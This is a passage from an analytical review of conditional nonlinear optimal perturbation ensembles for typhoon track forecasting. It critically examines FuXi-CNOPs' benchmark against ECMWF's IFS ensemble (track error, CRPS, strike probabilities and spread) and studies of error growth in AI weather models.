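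There were 18 forecast periods. Khanun turned sharply twice, so its five periods count twice, which makes 23 forecasts of a turn. The O-CNOPs ensemble covered the location, time and angle of the actual turn in 18 of the 23, compared with five for singular vectors and four for bred vectors. O-CNOPs also did best without Khanun's ten forecasts, covering the turn in 10 of the remaining 13, compared with four for singular vectors and three for bred vectors.

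A very wide ensemble can cover almost any track, so the share of members that predicted the turn is more informative than whether the ensemble covered the real track. Zhang and colleagues counted a member as correct if it placed the turn within 120 km and 12 hours of the real one and predicted its angle to within 10°.

| Time before the turn | Correct members, O-CNOPs | Correct members, singular vectors and bred vectors |
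|---|---|---|
| 1 day | more than 50% | more than 50% |
| 2 days | more than 50% | more than 50% |
| 3 days | more than 50% | less than 50% |
| 4 days | nearly 50% | less than 10% |
| 5 days | more than 30% | less than 10% |

The choice of tolerances hardly affects the ranking. Across the 27 combinations Zhang and colleagues tried, the overall share of correct members ranged from 10% to 63% for O-CNOPs, 3% to 38% for singular vectors and 2% to 33% for bred vectors.

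The ensemble means differed by a similar margin. In the 48 hours around the turn, the O-CNOPs mean reduced the control's track error by over 29% on average, while the other two means reduced it by less than 3%. It missed the turning point by 152 km and 8 hours, compared with 225 km and 11 hours for the control. But all three means predicted the angle of the turn less accurately than the control did, because the members turn at different places and times and averaging their tracks makes the turn more gradual.

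Five days before Typhoon Khanun's first turn, the control forecast and every member of the other two ensembles predicted that the storm would move into China. Five of the 21 O-CNOPs members correctly predicted a turn to the northeast (the share is given as about 30% in the paper's text). The turn depended on the subtropical high, which split into two ridges on either side of the storm. The O-CNOPs members differed in the strength and position of these ridges, and therefore in the steering flow, while the members of the other ensembles all had much the same high. The O-CNOPs starting perturbations formed a half ring around the storm and were strongest in the middle and lower atmosphere. The singular vectors were concentrated below the 800 hectopascal level, and the bred vectors above the 300 hectopascal level.

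### How fair the comparisons were

The settings in the 2025 test favoured O-CNOPs, because Zhang and colleagues had picked them in 2023 for giving that method its best results. Two of the five storms had also been part of the earlier study. This overlap probably doesn't explain O-CNOPs' advantage, which is just as clear for the three new storms. In the 16 cases from those storms, O-CNOPs covered the turn 12 times, while singular vectors and bred vectors each covered it twice.

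A more serious problem is that every storm in the test turned sharply. A forecaster doesn't know in advance which storms will turn, and an ensemble that often predicts abrupt turns may also predict them for storms that go straight on. The study contains no count of such false alarms, which are a real possibility because Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their settings tend to overestimate the uncertainty of the track. It would be useful to repeat the comparison with ordinary storms and with singular vectors large enough to give both ensembles the same spread. If O-CNOPs still did better, the advantage would have to come from the pattern of the perturbations.

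The methods used for comparison were also simpler than the ensembles that weather services run. None of these experiments included ECMWF's full combination of singular vectors, data assimilation and changes to the model. Zhang and colleagues leave to future work a comparison with the ensemble Kalman filter, a data assimilation method that produces its own set of starting states. They expect the filter to give too little spread unless forecasters artificially enlarge its perturbations.

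Duan is an author of all these comparisons. The 2025 study has co-authors from the Hong Kong Observatory, the University of Oklahoma and the Royal Meteorological Institute of Belgium, so it drew on outside expertise, but it isn't an independent replication. Chen and colleagues write in their review that O-CNOPs significantly improve typhoon track forecasts, especially for abnormal tracks, but they cite the group's 2023 study for this, and Duan and Mu both co-wrote the review. A stronger test would have an outside team choose the storms and tune each rival method as carefully as O-CNOPs.

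### Extra observations for FuXi

In 2025, Li and colleagues applied CNOPs to FuXi for a different purpose, to decide where a few extra observations would most improve a track forecast. Aircraft near a typhoon can release dropsondes, instruments that measure the air as they fall, but can cover only a small area. If a CNOP shows where errors in the starting state would grow most, measurements there should remove the most harmful errors.

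The experiment covered 11 starting times from four storms, Maysak (2020), In-Fa (2021), Chanthu (2021) and Khanun, all later than FuXi's training data. Li and colleagues ran FuXi from ERA5 for two days and used the result as a deliberately flawed starting state. They computed a CNOP for the following 24 hours and marked the area where it was strongest. Then they simulated dropsondes in that area by taking temperature, humidity and wind from ERA5 at eight pressure levels, with one sounding per degree of latitude and longitude. FuXi-En4DVar, a data assimilation system built on FuXi, combined these values with the flawed state, and FuXi made a three-day forecast from the result. They compared the forecast tracks with the track in ERA5, which they treated as the true one.

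The extra CNOP observations reduced the track error over the first 24 hours by an average of 55.9%. The same number of observations at random places in a large region of East Asia and the western Pacific reduced it by 45.7%, and random observations outside the sensitive area by 26.7%. A complete grid over the region, with about 17 times as many observations, reduced it by 52.7%. After the first day, the complete grid did best, with the CNOP observations about 6.5 percentage points behind. At 54 hours, random placement did better than the CNOP, possibly because Li and colleagues had optimised the CNOP for only 24 hours.

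Real dropsondes would probably help less, because the simulated ones had almost no measurement error and came from the same ERA5 data that supplied the true track. Random placement was also a weak baseline. The random points were spread over a region from 10 to 60 degrees north and 105 to 145 degrees east, so many were far from the storm, while the CNOP areas were mostly close to it. Some of the advantage may come from observing near the typhoon, and a plain circle around the storm would have been a stronger baseline. Qin and Mu (2011), in *Influence of conditional nonlinear optimal perturbations sensitivity on typhoon track forecasts*, had compared CNOP areas with singular-vector areas for seven typhoons in MM5, but the FuXi experiment did not include this comparison.

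The experiment supports one assumption behind FuXi-CNOPs, that a gradient search through FuXi can find places where errors in the starting state affect the track. But it used a single CNOP to remove errors, while an ensemble needs 15 that together represent the likely errors. The MM5 and WRF results do concern ensembles, and they make it plausible that O-CNOPs would also beat singular vectors and bred vectors in FuXi. They cannot show by how much or with which settings, since the window was 24 hours in MM5 and six in WRF. Finding out would take a direct comparison in FuXi, which would be much easier than it was in WRF because FuXi is fast.

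## The test on 91 past forecasts

In their 2026 paper, Li and colleagues tested FuXi-CNOPs against a complete rival system, ECMWF's IFS ensemble, rather than making that comparison. The test covered 91 forecasts of 62 tropical cyclones from 2018 to 2023: 51 forecasts of 35 storms in the western North Pacific and 40 forecasts of 27 storms in the North Atlantic. All the storms reached at least tropical-storm strength, with sustained winds of about 63 km/h or more.

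The researchers tested the system on 62 storms, 27 of which were in the Atlantic and so were not typhoons. Xinhua, Du and 许 wrongly reported that all 62 were typhoons.

FuXi's training data end in 2015, so the network could not have memorised the tracks of these storms. Li and colleagues took the European forecasts from TIGGE, a public archive of weather services' ensemble forecasts, and used them on the same 0.25-degree grid as FuXi. They compared both sets of forecast tracks with the best tracks.

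Each FuXi forecast began from a 12-hour forecast that had itself begun from ERA5. Starting directly from ERA5 would have given FuXi information from the future, because ERA5's map for midnight, universal time, uses measurements taken up to nine hours later. With the 12-hour forecast, the latest measurements are about three hours old for a start at midnight or noon, as in all eight examples in the paper. The IFS ensemble had fresher data, since ECMWF's starting states include measurements up to the start time and a little beyond. In this respect, the test was slightly harder for FuXi-CNOPs.

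### Track errors

The main score is the track error of the ensemble mean, averaged over the forecasts. For the first 12 hours the two systems did about equally well. Errors have had little time to grow by then, and the starting positions are uncertain. ECMWF's guide for forecasters puts the average error in a storm's location at the start of its forecasts at about 50 km. FuXi-CNOPs moved ahead after 18 hours and kept smaller errors until the test ended at 120 hours. The difference is significant at the 90% level from 36 hours onwards.

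The 32.33% in the announcement is the largest reduction at any single lead time, so the average reduction must be smaller. The text of the paper gives only this peak, without its lead time or any errors in kilometres. A five-day forecast with a position every six hours has 20 lead times, and the highest of 20 uncertain percentages is probably partly due to chance. Du wrote that the system reduced "maximum track errors" by up to 32.33%, which would mean that the worst forecasts had improved by about a third, but the paper does not claim this.

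According to ECMWF's guide, the mean of the IFS ensemble was off by about 190 km after three days and 320 km after five in 2016. A 32.33% reduction would be about 61 km on the third day or 103 km on the fifth. That is less than the 160 km implied by the Shanghai Typhoon Model's larger errors, but it could still determine whether a city is inside the area of the worst winds.

### Speed and direction

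Li and colleagues also split each track error into two parts. The along-track error is measured along the storm's direction of travel and is negative when the forecast storm lags behind the real one. The cross-track error is measured at right angles to that direction and is negative when the forecast storm is too far left. If a storm is moving due north and the forecast places it 80 km south and 60 km west of its actual position, the along-track error is −80 km, the cross-track error is −60 km, and the total track error is √(80² + 60²) = 100 km.

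In most of the IFS ensemble's forecasts, both parts of the error were negative, so its storms tended to move too slowly and too far to the left. For FuXi-CNOPs, both parts averaged close to zero. Li and colleagues take the near-zero along-track error as a sign that the system estimates a storm's speed precisely. The individual errors also clustered tightly around zero, which is better evidence than the average, since one forecast 200 km ahead and another 200 km behind would also average to zero.

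ECMWF's guide puts the slow bias at 1.0 to 1.5 km/h on average, which adds up to between 120 and 180 km over five days. If the typical five-day error is 320 km (treated here as a root-mean-square value), removing a bias of 180 km would leave √(320² − 180²) = 265 km, or 17% less. Removing 120 km would reduce the error by 7%. A forecaster might therefore close a good part of the gap by moving the storms in the European forecasts along a little faster, but the paper's main text contains no comparison with an IFS ensemble corrected in this way.

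Such a correction would work less well if a few storms cause most of the bias. *An Investigation of Large Along-Track Errors in Extratropical Transitioning North Atlantic Tropical Cyclones* examined 393 ECMWF ensemble forecasts of 85 Atlantic storms between 2008 and 2016. In the 27 forecasts it singled out for their slow bias, the ensemble lagged more than 500 km behind the storm within 72 hours. These storms were moving fast, curving back towards the east and turning into mid-latitude weather systems. A few similar cases among the 91 forecasts would greatly affect the averages.

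The leftward bias is harder to explain, because ECMWF's forecasts tend to err to the right of the track, according to its guide. The guide may cover other oceans, and a different choice of storms could reverse the direction of the bias. Forecasting turns too late could also explain both biases in the test. If a typhoon turns from northwest to northeast but the forecast storm continues northwest for another day, the forecast storm will be behind the real one and to its left.

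### A score for all the members

To judge the full set of tracks, Li and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It is a penalty, so lower values are better. The paper defines it as

CRPS = 2*E*|*X* − *Y*| − *E*|*X* − *X*′| − *E*|*Y* − *Y*′|.

Here *X* and *X*′ are two positions drawn independently from the ensemble, *Y* and *Y*′ are two drawn from the observations, *E* is the average, and the bars denote distance. Each storm has only one observed position at a given time, so the last term is zero. The first term penalises distance between the members and the storm, and the second rewards distance between members. Most textbooks use half this value, which does not affect percentages.

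Suppose the storm is at +50 km on a line and three members are at −100, 0 and +100 km. Their average distance from the storm is 83.3 km. The average distance between two members picked at random, allowing the same one twice, is 88.9 km. The score is 2 × 83.3 − 88.9 = 77.8. If all three members are at 0, the ensemble mean is unchanged, but the score worsens to 100 because there is no spread to subtract.

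| Positions of the members | Average distance from the storm | Average distance between members | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100, 0, +100 km | 83.3 km | 88.9 km | 77.8 |
| 0, 0, 0 km | 50 km | 0 km | 100 |
| +20, +20, +20 km | 30 km | 0 km | 60 |

The ensemble in the last row has the best score because it is closer to the storm, even though it shows no uncertainty in its forecast. A lower CRPS can therefore come from better positions, better spread or both.

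As with the track errors, the two systems had about equal CRPS up to 12 hours, and FuXi-CNOPs did better from 24 to 120 hours, by up to 29.2%. The difference is significant at the 90% level from 36 hours, and at the 95% level for most of those lead times. Du describes the 29.2% as an improvement in the accuracy of uncertainty quantification. But if every distance in the calculation shrank by 32.33%, including the distances between members, the CRPS would shrink by 32.33% too. A 29.2% fall is roughly what one would expect from an ensemble that is closer to the storm but no better at representing its uncertainty.

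Having fewer members probably made FuXi-CNOPs's score slightly worse. When the calculation pairs each member with itself, as in the example, the average score of a reliable ensemble of *N* random members is 1 + 1/*N* times that of an infinitely large one. This makes the score 3.2% worse with 31 members and 2.0% worse with 51. The members of FuXi-CNOPs are not random, so these figures are only estimates, but the effect is clearly small.

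### The chance of a strike

Officials planning an evacuation usually want to know how likely a storm is to hit a particular place, which ECMWF calls the strike probability. *IFS upgrade brings many improvements and unifies medium-range resolutions* by Lang, Schepers and Rodwell (2023), for example, includes a map of the probability that Cyclone Ilsa would pass within 120 km of each place during the next ten days. FuXi-CNOPs did no better than the IFS ensemble on strike probabilities. None of the three news reports mentions this result.

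One of the two scores Li and colleagues used was the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a strike and 0 for a miss. Lower scores are better. A forecast probability of 23% scores about 0.6 if the storm hits and 0.05 if it doesn't. The two systems had similar Brier scores.

The other score comes from the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how well a forecast separates the places that a storm hits from those it misses. Suppose a storm will hit two of ten cities. If officials warn every city with a strike probability above 30%, they might warn one of the two and also one of the other eight, for a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 12.5%. If they lower the threshold to 10%, they might warn both cities that the storm hits but also three that it misses, which raises the rates to 100%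 and 37.5%. The score is the area under the curve of hit rates plotted against false alarm rates, which is 0.84 for these two thresholds. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect forecast 1. FuXi-CNOPs scored slightly lower than the IFS ensemble.

Li and colleagues conclude from the similar Brier scores that the two systems are about equally reliable, meaning that their probabilities match the actual frequencies equally well. But the Brier score combines reliability with the ability to separate strikes from misses, so two systems can have the same score even if one is more reliable. A reliability diagram would test reliability directly by showing, for example, how often storms hit places that were given a 20 to 30% chance. ECMWF's guide includes one for its own ensemble at ten days, which shows reasonably good reliability with some overconfidence.

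FuXi-CNOPs has much smaller track errors than the IFS ensemble but is no better at predicting strikes. This may be partly because the IFS ensemble tends to move storms too slowly. If Li and colleagues counted a strike at any time during the forecast, as ECMWF does, a forecast storm that follows the right path too slowly would have large track errors but still hit most of the right places, so its strike map would be almost correct. FuXi-CNOPs would then lose much of the advantage it gets from predicting speed better.

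Li and colleagues suggest that the ROC result comes instead from how FuXi was trained. Its developers trained the network to minimise the mean squared error, which favours predictions close to the average when several outcomes are possible. This would smooth the forecasts and make high-risk and low-risk places look more alike. The number of ensemble members may also have contributed. The smallest probability above zero is 3.2% with 31 members and 2.0% with 51, so the larger ensemble can distinguish more finely between small risks.

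### Too little spread on the later days

In a preprint posted in February 2026, Li and colleagues describe the system's ratio of skill to spread as close to one, like that of the IFS ensemble, and present this as a sign of reliability. They repeat this in the journal version, but add in the discussion that the spread falls below the root-mean-square error at longer lead times, without saying by how much. The ensemble is therefore overconfident several days ahead, when the spread is most useful.

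The ratio also depends on how one averages the errors. The spread is a root-mean-square distance, so in a reliable ensemble it should match the root-mean-square error of the mean. The plain average error is smaller, by about 11% if the position errors follow bell curves of equal width in both directions. In that case, an ensemble whose spread equals the average error has about 11% too little spread. The paper defines the error of a single forecast but does not state which kind of average it uses for the ratio.

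Li and colleagues write that the lack of spread may also come from training on squared error, which would slow the growth of differences between members. Another likely cause is that FuXi-CNOPs, unlike the IFS ensemble, does not perturb the model while it runs. Li and colleagues propose a remedy called C-NFSV, which chooses perturbations to the starting state and to the model's steps together. 许 reports that the team plans to add a module for perturbing the model.

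The preprint already recommended C-NFSV, but as a general "breakthrough" and without mentioning any lack of spread. The journal version also adds an explanation for the lower ROC area, the number of Atlantic storms, and a sentence defending the choice of benchmark. The headline percentages are the same in both. The journal received the revised manuscript 18 days after the preprint appeared, and the additions read like answers to reviewers.

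### FuXi's share of the improvement

The benchmark compares two whole systems, as weather centres routinely do with, for example, the American and European systems. Such a test is useful to a weather service choosing between two systems. But the paper proposes a method for choosing perturbations, O-CNOPs, and gives it much of the credit. The comparison cannot show how much O-CNOPs contributed, because the two systems also have different forecast models, starting data and numbers of members.

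The simplest way to find out would be to score FuXi's control forecast separately. This would require no additional forecasts, because the control is already one of the 31 members. The main text does not report the control's errors. It cites nine supplementary figures on the choice of settings, the two oceans, the strike scores and the energy of the perturbations, but describes none of them as a comparison with the control.

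FuXi itself is probably responsible for much of the improvement. The perturbations come in opposite pairs, so the mean track can differ from the control track only through nonlinear effects. The near-zero biases in speed and direction are particularly hard to attribute to the perturbations, because a pair of opposite changes has no built-in tendency to make storms faster or shift their tracks to the right.

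Earlier results with O-CNOPs allow a rough estimate of how much of the improvement comes from O-CNOPs, although they come from physics-based models. If the IFS ensemble has a five-day error of 320 km, a 32.33% reduction gives FuXi-CNOPs an error of 217 km. For Typhoon Matsa, the full O-CNOPs ensemble at the largest perturbation size improved on the control by 5.9%. If O-CNOPs improved FuXi's forecasts by the same percentage, the control's error would be 230 km, already 28% better than the IFS ensemble. For the sharply turning storms in WRF, the improvement around the turn was over 29%. If the improvement for FuXi were 29%, the control's error would be 305 km, only 5% better than the IFS ensemble, and most of the improvement would come from O-CNOPs. The first estimate is probably closer, because most storms do not turn so sharply.

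Results from a related Fudan system also suggest that O-CNOPs are not essential for beating ECMWF on tracks. In *Revealing the Potential of Learnable Perturbation Ensemble Forecast Model for Tropical Cyclone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that FuXi-ENS, which learns its perturbations from data, also predicted tracks more accurately than ECMWF's ensemble, and its ensemble had less spread.

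Even if the control accounts for most of the gain in the mean track, O-CNOPs could still be valuable for the spread, which a single forecast cannot provide. Testing this would require other FuXi ensembles with the same number of members, for example with random perturbations of the same size or with singular vectors. Random perturbations need no search, so an ensemble that used them would take about an eighth of the computing that FuXi-CNOPs needs, based on the earlier estimate of 50 rounds per search.

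### Older versions of the European ensemble

Li and colleagues label all the European forecasts as IFS version 48r1. This cannot be correct for most of the test period, because the archive holds forecasts from the versions in use at the time, and ECMWF introduced 48r1 on 27 June 2023, as Lang and colleagues report. ECMWF introduced version 47r3 on 12 October 2021, according to its slides (ECMWF, 2023).

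The paper shows maps for eight forecasts. Only those for Doksuri, Idalia and Nigel, from July to September 2023, began after the change to 48r1. The forecasts for Aere, Roke and Fiona date from 2022, when 47r3 was in use. Those for Theta, in November 2020, and Chanthu, in September 2021, came from even older versions.

The difference affects the result because the upgrade reduced the ensemble's track errors by up to 10%. According to Lang and colleagues, this was mainly because the model's storms lagged behind less. If an older version had an error of 100 at the peak, 48r1 had 90 and FuXi-CNOPs had 67.67, the advantage of FuXi-CNOPs over 48r1 would be 24.8%. The actual effect is probably smaller, because 10% is also a peak and some of the 91 forecasts came from 48r1. ECMWF's guide reports that the next version, 49r1, predicts mean tracks about as well as 48r1, so a comparison with 49r1 would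 need about the same correction.

### Running the test as a real forecast

A weather service could not run FuXi-CNOPs exactly as Li and colleagues tested it, because the 12-hour forecasts that supplied its starting states need ERA5 data, and even the preliminary version appears about five days late. They criticise other AI ensembles for the same reliance on ERA5. A live system would have to start from the weather service's own estimate of the current weather. That estimate would include newer observations, which should help, but it would also differ somewhat from FuXi's training data, which might make the forecasts less accurate.

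Li and colleagues don't say whether they drew the search's target box around the observed track or the forecast one. If they used the observed track, the search also had information about where the storm would go. The advantage would probably have been small for most storms. The box's margin of about 550 km to the north and south is well above the typical five-day error of 320 km, so a box around the control forecast's track would usually cover most of the same area. The two boxes would differ most when the control forecast went badly wrong, and for those storms a box around the observed track could help the ensemble include that track.

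Li and colleagues present the test as rigorous validation on new data because FuXi's training period does not overlap with it. But they do not identify in the main text which storms they used to tune the system's own three settings. If the same storms appear in the test, the results will be somewhat too favourable. Tuning so few settings could hardly account for a difference of 30%, though it could account for a few percentage points.

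### How much 91 forecasts can show

Li and colleagues do not explain in the paper how they selected the 62 storms. Xinhua and 许 call them typical but give no criteria. About 260 storms reached tropical-storm strength in the two oceans in those six years, so the test includes roughly a quarter of them. Most storms also had many possible starting times, since ECMWF issues ensemble forecasts at least twice a day, but the test uses an average of one and a half per storm.

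Leaving storms out could have an innocent reason. Nobody can score a five-day forecast of a storm that lasts three days, for instance, and each forecast requires its own set of searches. But without a stated rule, readers cannot tell whether the sample favours one system. It would also be useful to know how many of the forecasts covered the approach to land. The Idalia example began at noon, universal time, on 30 August 2023, minutes after the hurricane came ashore in Florida.

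The significance tests treat the 91 forecasts as independent, although there are only 62 storms. Two forecasts of one storm, made a day or two apart, share much of the same steering flow and often go wrong in the same way. In the worst case, all the forecasts of a storm provide the same information, and the effective sample size is close to 62. The uncertainty in the average is then larger by a factor of √(91/62), or 1.21. A result that was just significant at the 95% level, with a *p*-value of 0.05, would have a *p*-value of about 0.11. One at the 90% level would go from 0.10 to about 0.18. (The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two systems were equally good.)

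Li and colleagues used Student's *t*-test but do not specify in the main text whether they paired the two systems' errors for each forecast. Pairing would usually make the test more sensitive, because some storms are difficult for every system. ECMWF's *Tropical Cyclone forecast performance statistics* compares two versions of its model on identical samples and calculates 95% confidence intervals with the bootstrap. This method draws a new random sample from the existing forecasts, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference. ECMWF did this 1,000 times. Li and colleagues could have accounted for the dependence between forecasts of the same storm by drawing whole storms instead of single forecasts.

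Li and colleagues analysed the Pacific and Atlantic forecasts separately and report consistent results for both track error and CRPS. This makes a chance result somewhat less likely, because the two groups share no storms and have mostly different steering flows, so a lucky selection in one ocean would not explain an advantage in the other.

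## Whether the perturbations behave like real forecast errors

An ensemble can get a good CRPS just by placing its members closer to the storm, so a good score isn't enough to establish that FuXi-CNOPs represents uncertainty correctly. The starting perturbations must also resemble the errors in real starting states and grow in FuXi about as fast as such errors grow in the atmosphere. Li and colleagues use maps of the perturbations to argue that the system does represent track uncertainty. Other researchers have measured how errors grow in AI weather models, but none of them tested FuXi-CNOPs.

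### The perturbation maps

Li and colleagues map the first three CNOPs for two storms. For Typhoon Chanthu, in a forecast that began on 10 September 2021, most of the energy is in the spiral rainbands, the curved lines of thunderstorms around the centre. These bands often touch the edge of the subtropical high, which helps determine where a typhoon turns. For Theta, an Atlantic storm of November 2020, the energy is concentrated in two places. The stronger concentration is where the storm interacted with the subtropical high, and Li and colleagues link it to Theta's later turn to the north. The weaker one is in the eyewall, the ring of violent wind around the eye. Li and colleagues argue that an uneven eyewall changes the storm's winds and therefore its track.

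Li and colleagues also averaged the perturbations over all 91 forecasts to see how their energy varies with height. The wind part of the energy peaks between 400 and 300 hectopascals, roughly 7 to 9 km up, and the temperature part between 925 and 700 hectopascals, in the lowest 3 km. They connect the upper peak with the storm's warm core and the conversion of temperature contrasts into wind, and the lower peak with moist convection, the thunderstorms that draw on damp air near the sea surface. The profiles for the Pacific and the Atlantic look similar.

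The researchers conclude from these patterns that the ensemble captures the main sources of uncertainty and that forecasters can interpret it in physical terms. Duan told Xu that small errors in the storm's core, in its rainbands and near the subtropical high snowball. Li Hao compared the method to a full medical check-up that shows at a glance where problems are likely.

The system is interpretable in that a forecaster can trace an unusual track to a specific change in the starting weather, because each perturbed member is the control plus or minus a single CNOP. If all the members that turn north start with a weaker subtropical high, for instance, the forecaster knows to check new observations of that high first. Li and colleagues point out that this is harder with AI ensembles whose members come from changes to a network's internal variables. But the perturbations do not explain how FuXi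 gets from one weather map to the next, so the forecast model is as opaque as before, although 许's article presents the system as opening AI's "black box".

### How much of the pattern the search builds in

The location of the perturbations is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search scores them only on the wind differences they produce in a box around the storm's track within 12 hours. A wind of 20 metres per second carries a disturbance about 860 km in that time, so changes to the weather over Europe cannot score well for a storm near Taiwan, however much they might matter a week later. Among places close enough to affect the box, the search will tend to favour those with strong winds and sharp contrasts, and a typhoon has the strongest of both. The maps would therefore probably show energy in and around the storm even if most real track errors came from somewhere else.

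The result is different over a longer window. Pu and colleagues computed CNOPs in FuXi that grow most over five days, with a target box of 10 by 10 degrees around the storm's forecast position at the end of that period. They found that weather systems far from the storm matter more for long-range track forecasts. Both results can be correct, since nearby errors have the largest effect in the first hours and distant errors take time to reach the storm.

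The two peaks in height may also have simpler explanations. Six of FuXi's 13 levels are at or above the 300-hectopascal level, where there is less than a third of the atmosphere's mass. If the averages in the search give all 13 levels equal weight, as the paper's formulas seem to imply, a disturbance at the upper levels is counted several times, because those levels are close together. In the group's WRF forecasts of Typhoon Khanun, which used another window and another measure of size, the O-CNOPs were strongest in the middle and lower atmosphere. The lower peak consists only of temperature changes, because FuXi-CNOPs does not perturb humidity. Pu and colleagues left humidity out of their own measure because AI models still have difficulty with moist processes. Energy at the height where moist convection begins fits Li and colleagues' explanation, but it doesn't show that convection makes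 the perturbations grow.

Better evidence would come from changing one area at a time and seeing how far the storm moves. The 2025 dropsonde experiment did something close to this, but only for the first day and with a single CNOP.

### Aere and the storm next door

Li and colleagues also compare where the two ensembles have the most spread in the steering flow. Their main example is a forecast for Typhoon Aere that began on 1 July 2022. FuXi-CNOPs had its largest spread on the southwestern side of Aere, where the southwesterly steering flow met the storm's own winds. The IFS ensemble had a second maximum over the South China Sea, between 15 and 20 degrees north and 110 and 120 degrees east. Li and colleagues attribute this second maximum to the monsoon there and conclude that the IFS ensemble's spread is less well focused on the storm.

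A simpler explanation for ECMWF's second maximum is Chaba, another tropical storm that was crossing that part of the South China Sea on 1 July and struck Guangdong as a typhoon the next day. ECMWF's ensemble covers the whole world, so it has to represent uncertainty around every storm at once. FuXi-CNOPs showed no second maximum because its search concerned only Aere.

The maps also show the spread at the very start of the forecast, before either model has computed anything. In FuXi-CNOPs, all of that spread comes from the perturbations. Since the members come in opposite pairs around the control, the spread in the eastward wind at any place is

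spread² = (2/31) × (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*₁₅²),

where *p*ₖ is the change that the *k*-th CNOP makes to the wind there. Li and colleagues present the match between the spread and the sensitive areas for Chanthu and Theta as a sign that the CNOPs capture the uncertainty that affects the track. But they identified the sensitive areas from the CNOPs in the first place, so the two maps were bound to match. A map of the spread on the third or fourth day, next to a map of where the forecast winds actually went wrong, would be much more informative.

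### A check in a physics-based model

A search for the largest response might also find changes to which FuXi responds more strongly than the real atmosphere would, and no map would reveal this. Image-recognition networks are known to have a similar weakness, misreading a picture after tiny, carefully chosen changes that no human would notice. The risk is greater for CNOPs than for random perturbations, because CNOPs are chosen to produce extreme responses.

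Pu and colleagues tested for this problem by adding perturbations computed in FuXi to the starting states of WRF, the physics-based regional model. They used 12 typhoons from 2020 to 2023, including storms that moved west, moved northwest or curved back towards the northeast. WRF ran on a 15 km grid over most of the western North Pacific. The perturbations grew quickly in both models, faster than random perturbations or differences between older and newer forecasts. WRF shares no code or training data with FuXi, so the CNOPs cannot be only a quirk of the network.

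This is the best available evidence that gradients computed in FuXi point to real instabilities of the atmosphere. It applies only indirectly to FuXi-CNOPs, because Pu and colleagues optimised their perturbations over 120 hours and removed the finest patterns from the gradient. Li and colleagues describe no such filter and have not published a similar test of their 12-hour perturbations in a physics-based model. The teams also overlap, since Li Hao is an author of both papers and Mu Mu, who led the work on the 12 typhoons, helped invent the CNOP.

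In the same experiment, FuXi's unperturbed forecasts for the 12 storms had a mean five-day track error of 272 km, 29% lower than the 382 km for ECMWF's operational forecasts. The comparison favours FuXi, which started directly from ERA5, and 12 storms are a small sample. Still, the result is consistent with the view that most of the headline improvement comes from the model and not from the perturbations.

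Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, also responds plausibly to local disturbances. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023), Hakim and Masanam ran four classic experiments with it, disturbing the atmosphere in one place and watching the effect develop and travel. They concluded that the network had learned realistic physics for these cases, but they did not run a physics-based model to compare the details.

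### The butterfly effect in AI models

Researchers who study the limits of forecasting often use "the butterfly effect" to mean that errors grow faster the smaller they are, which is narrower than the everyday meaning that small causes can have large consequences. A minute difference in temperature can change where a thundercloud forms, and within 6 to 12 hours the whole pattern of clouds is different. These differences spread through waves in the air and the outflow at the tops of the clouds. They then grow within the large-scale winds and, after about two weeks, affect even the largest weather patterns. Because smaller errors grow faster, better observations can extend forecasts only up to a fixed limit.

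To measure this growth, researchers use difference kinetic energy, or DKE:

DKE = var(*u*) + var(*v*),

where *u* and *v* are the eastward and northward winds and "var" is the variance across the members of the ensemble. Suppose three members have eastward winds of 9, 10 and 11 metres per second at some place, and northward winds of 4, 5 and 6. Each variance is 1, so the DKE is 2 metres squared per second squared. Researchers usually average it over the globe. Because DKE depends on the square of the differences, members that are a thousand times closer together have a millionth of the DKE.

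Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that Pangu-Weather completely failed to reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors. But it behaved much like a physics-based model, with some deficits, when the perturbations were as large as the uncertainty in today's initial conditions.

In a 2026 follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig tested Pangu-Weather and five newer AI models of different designs. They started every run on 26 June 2021, a day of strong thunderstorms over North America, and used five ensemble members per model. They took the perturbations from ECMWF's data assimilation and scaled them down to 0.1% of their normal size. For comparison, they also ran ICON, a German physics-based model, on grids from 80 km down to 2.5 km.

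On the finest grid, ICON's DKE rose about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours, so the wind differences grew about 316-fold. Perturbations that began at 0.1% of the size of a normal starting error therefore grew to nearly a third of its size. If the DKE had doubled once a day, they would have reached only 0.12% in that time.

None of the AI models reproduced this behaviour in a physically consistent way. Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a much larger model from Microsoft, showed no rapid growth. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed some, but it came from numerical noise. Graphics processors often round numbers coarsely to save time, and the rounding errors acted as extra perturbations larger than the ones under test. When Selz and Craig ran FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors, the fast growth disappeared. The table compares ICON with the four AI runs free of this noise: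 Pangu-Weather, Aurora, and the ordinary-processor runs of FourCastNet and NeuralGCM.

| Behaviour of tiny perturbations | ICON | AI models without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the first 12 hours | very rapid | slow, or a slight decline |
| Location of growth | areas of heavy rain | much as in an ordinary ensemble |
| Correlation with ECMWF's usual spread pattern | about 0.2 | above 0.5 |
| Share of growth from converging and diverging winds | over 50% | 30 to 40% |
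| Limit of predictability | 12 to 13 days | none found |

If the DKE doubles once a day whatever its size, as in the last row, reducing the starting errors to a thousandth would extend useful forecasts by about 20 days, because the DKE would start at a millionth of its original value and need about 20 doublings to grow back. Further reductions would add more days without limit. Simulations with ICON and other physics-based models indicate that the real atmosphere does not allow this.

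After about 48 hours, though, the DKE grew at a similar rate in all the models, both AI and physics-based. It doubled in about a day, so the wind error doubled about every two days. The AI models therefore simulate the later, large-scale stage of error growth well. The experiment covers only one starting date, and it compares the AI models with another model because nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with a tiny change.

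In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) extend the question to AI models trained to produce ensembles. They ran or obtained 50-member forecasts from GenCast, AIFS-ENS, FourCastNet 3 and the ensemble version of NeuralGCM, all for the same June date. In all four, the largest differences between members moved to larger weather patterns over five days, as they should. The researchers also report that the models have difficulty reproducing the fast early growth of small-scale differences.

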